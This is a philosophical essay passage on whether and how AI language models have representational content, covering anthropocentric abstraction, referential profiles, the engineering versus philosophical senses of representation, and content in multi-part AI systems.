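In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever start with theories on which content depends on relations to the outside world, such as Kripke's. They then remove what is specific to people, looking for a more general pattern that other kinds of system could fit. They call this method *anthropocentric abstraction*. Their reason is that aliens, if there are any, could presumably mean things and talk about them with very different bodies and machinery, so the peculiarities of human communication can't be essential to content.

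It is easy to remove too many features from a theory made for animals. A theory on which content depends on "some kind of relation to the environment" would apply to almost anything and explain nothing. If we remove too few, models will fail to meet the theory's conditions only because they differ from us in some unimportant way. We therefore need a reason to keep some features and drop others, and Cappelen and Dever look for one by asking what we want an account of content to do.

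They adapt a principle from Timothy Williamson. In his example, a man called Alex thinks he can read people's characters in their faces. He looks at Bea and forms several beliefs about her character, all of them false. By chance, they are all true of Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand. If the best interpretation made as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible, he would be thinking about Ceres, which is absurd. Williamson suggests maximising *knowledge* instead. Alex can see that Bea is in front of him, so he knows something about her but nothing about Ceres.

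Cappelen and Dever change the principle in one respect. For AI systems, they would choose the theory of content that maximises what *we*, the interpreters, come to know. If a bank's program classifies a customer as high risk, we want to learn something about her from that classification.

The principle is less decisive for a model trained on the islanders' letters. Suppose one of its states marks 100 statements about the islands as true, but 5 of them are mistakes that all the islanders share. We might learn 95 facts about the islands if we take the state to be about the islands, or 100 facts about the islanders' writing if we take it to be about what they write. A sailor looking for food would prefer the facts about the islands, while a historian of folk medicine might prefer the facts about the writing.

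Cappelen and Dever accept that interests help to settle such questions. This brings them closer to Egan, although they use interests to choose a general theory rather than to label individual states. Once we have chosen the theory, causal facts would determine what each output is about. However, they concentrate on outputs and say that extending the method to internal states will be especially hard. Some of their comparisons are also out of date. In 2021 they described AI systems as largely single-purpose tools, which no longer fits the leading models.

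### Reference as a profile

The physicist Joo Yull Rhee proposes a different revision in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. He thinks the debate relies on *referential atomism*, the idea of a single link between one word and one thing. We can't inspect such a link in other people. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can describe it, distinguish it from other places, draw the right inferences and accept corrections. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a *referential profile*. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, while a model can inherit parts of them from text.

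He also explains how training could store a profile. For each token v that might come next, the model computes a score z_v and turns the scores into probabilities p(v). The loss L then changes with each score at the rate

∂L/∂z_v = p(v) − 1 if v is the token that came next, and p(v) otherwise

Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of", a model gives "France" a probability of 0.7 and "Texas" 0.1. If the next word is "France", the loss changes at a rate of −0.3 with respect to the score for "France" and 0.1 with respect to the score for "Texas", so training raises the first score and lowers the second. A text about a drive from Dallas to Paris, Texas, would have the opposite effect. Over many texts, training adjusts the weights so that the model distinguishes the contexts in which each city is relevant.

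As evidence that models have such profiles, Rhee cites the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which treats a name made of several tokens as one unit. He also cites Dai and colleagues (2022), who found "knowledge neurons" in BERT that contributed to the expression of particular facts. If the same neurons matter when the question is worded differently, the model isn't just responding to a fixed string.

The profile account describes what models do with names better than an account based on a single link could. It explains less well which thing, if any, a profile is about. People can describe Sherlock Holmes, tell him apart from Watson and correct each other about his address, but there was no such detective. Rhee relies on human contact with the world to distinguish profiles of real things from profiles like this one, and he calls a model's reference derivative for that reason. His account of error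 also covers only some cases. If a user asks about Paris in France and the model describes the one in Texas, it has activated the wrong profile. But if everyone believes that coconut milk cures fever, the mistake is part of the right profile. When a model repeats it, the account doesn't settle whether the model has misrepresented coconut milk or accurately represented what people say.

### Is it the same concept of representation?

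According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from those in cognitive science and scientific modelling. The differences concern semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and how representations are used.

In machine learning, a representation is usually just an internal encoding that helps a system learn and generalise. A network's vector for a photograph counts as a representation even if nothing would make it false. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that researchers sometimes shift from this engineering sense to the philosophical one, as when they claim that different models converge because reality has a single structure. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) finds a similar confusion between functional and relational notions of representation.

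These are good reasons not to infer content from the word "representation". But a system with representations in the engineering sense could also have some in the stricter sense, so the difference between the two concepts isn't evidence that the system lacks content about the world. Cognitive science has no settled standard for what counts as a representation. In a 2025 podcast transcript from The Transmitter, the philosopher Luis Favela complains that his colleagues assume everyone knows what neuroscientists mean by the term.

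### Contents without a human name

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that models have contents that match no human concept. Models and people are rewarded for different things, so a model might divide up the world differently, even though people wrote its training text. Kryszak gives an example of the reverse, a human concept that a model might lack. He imagines a chess game in which the white pieces end up in the shape of a heart, and asks whether a language model would guess that the players are more likely to marry. A model could track every piece but have no state that represents the heart, which a human player would notice at once.

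Unfamiliar contents make it harder to identify mistakes. Suppose a state becomes active for 70 texts about coconuts and 30 about oysters. It is wrong 30 times if it represents coconuts, but never if it represents food that one has to crack open. We could explain away any state's errors by assigning it a broader content like this, as with the frog's flies and bees. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* criticizes most research on the inner workings of models for not addressing misrepresentation.

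To choose between the two contents, we need to know how the model uses the state. The state's response to oysters is correct if the state helps the model recommend a tool for opening things, but an error if it helps the model identify what grows on trees. An experimenter could test this by strengthening the state while the model writes about lunch and checking whether the text starts to mention knives or palms.

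None of this favours content about text over content about the world. "Food that one has to crack open" is as much about the world as "coconut" is, and it's doubtful that a frog's state matches our concept of a fly.

### When the system has many parts

Many AI systems in 2026 combine one or more language models with a search engine, a memory and software tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what bears the content in such a system and suggest that different parts may get their content in different ways. Cappelen and Dever had noted that programs split and merge much more easily than people do.

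Suppose a drone photographs the north beach. One model examines the picture and saves a note, "coconuts, north beach". A week later a second model reads the note and sends an islander there, but a storm has washed the coconuts away. Something in this system is out of date, which might be the note, the second model's activations as it reads the note, or a state of the whole system.

The note is an English sentence, so it has at least derived content. It might have more if the system relies on it as a person relies on memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with Alzheimer's disease who constantly consults a notebook has beliefs that are partly in the notebook. On a teleosemantic theory, how developers trained the system also matters. If they trained the two models together and rewarded them when islanders came back with coconuts, the whole procedure of saving and reading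 notes could have the function of tracking coconuts. If they trained the models separately and then connected them, each would have only the functions its own training gave it.

The parts can also be linked to the world in different ways. The note's information about where the coconuts were comes from a photograph and doesn't depend on what anyone believed about the beach. But the second model may have learned what coconuts are entirely from text. Its state as it processes the note would then depend on a camera for the part of its content about location and on people for the part about coconuts.

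Nicholas Shea's recent work suggests one way to decide whether to treat the whole system as a single bearer of content. As Sprevak and Fallon describe it, he argues that an agent needs representations that are coherent in some sense, and a mechanism that keeps them coherent. Suppose the second model learned in training that no palms grow on the north beach. If the system can detect and resolve the conflict with the note, we have a stronger case for saying that the system as a whole believes something about the beach. Otherwise, we should probably assign content to its parts separately.

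Interventions alone would not show which part of the system bears the content. Editing the note, changing the second model's activations or swapping the drone's photograph could each send the islander to the wrong beach. We would also need to know which parts training had adjusted when earlier islanders came back with nothing.
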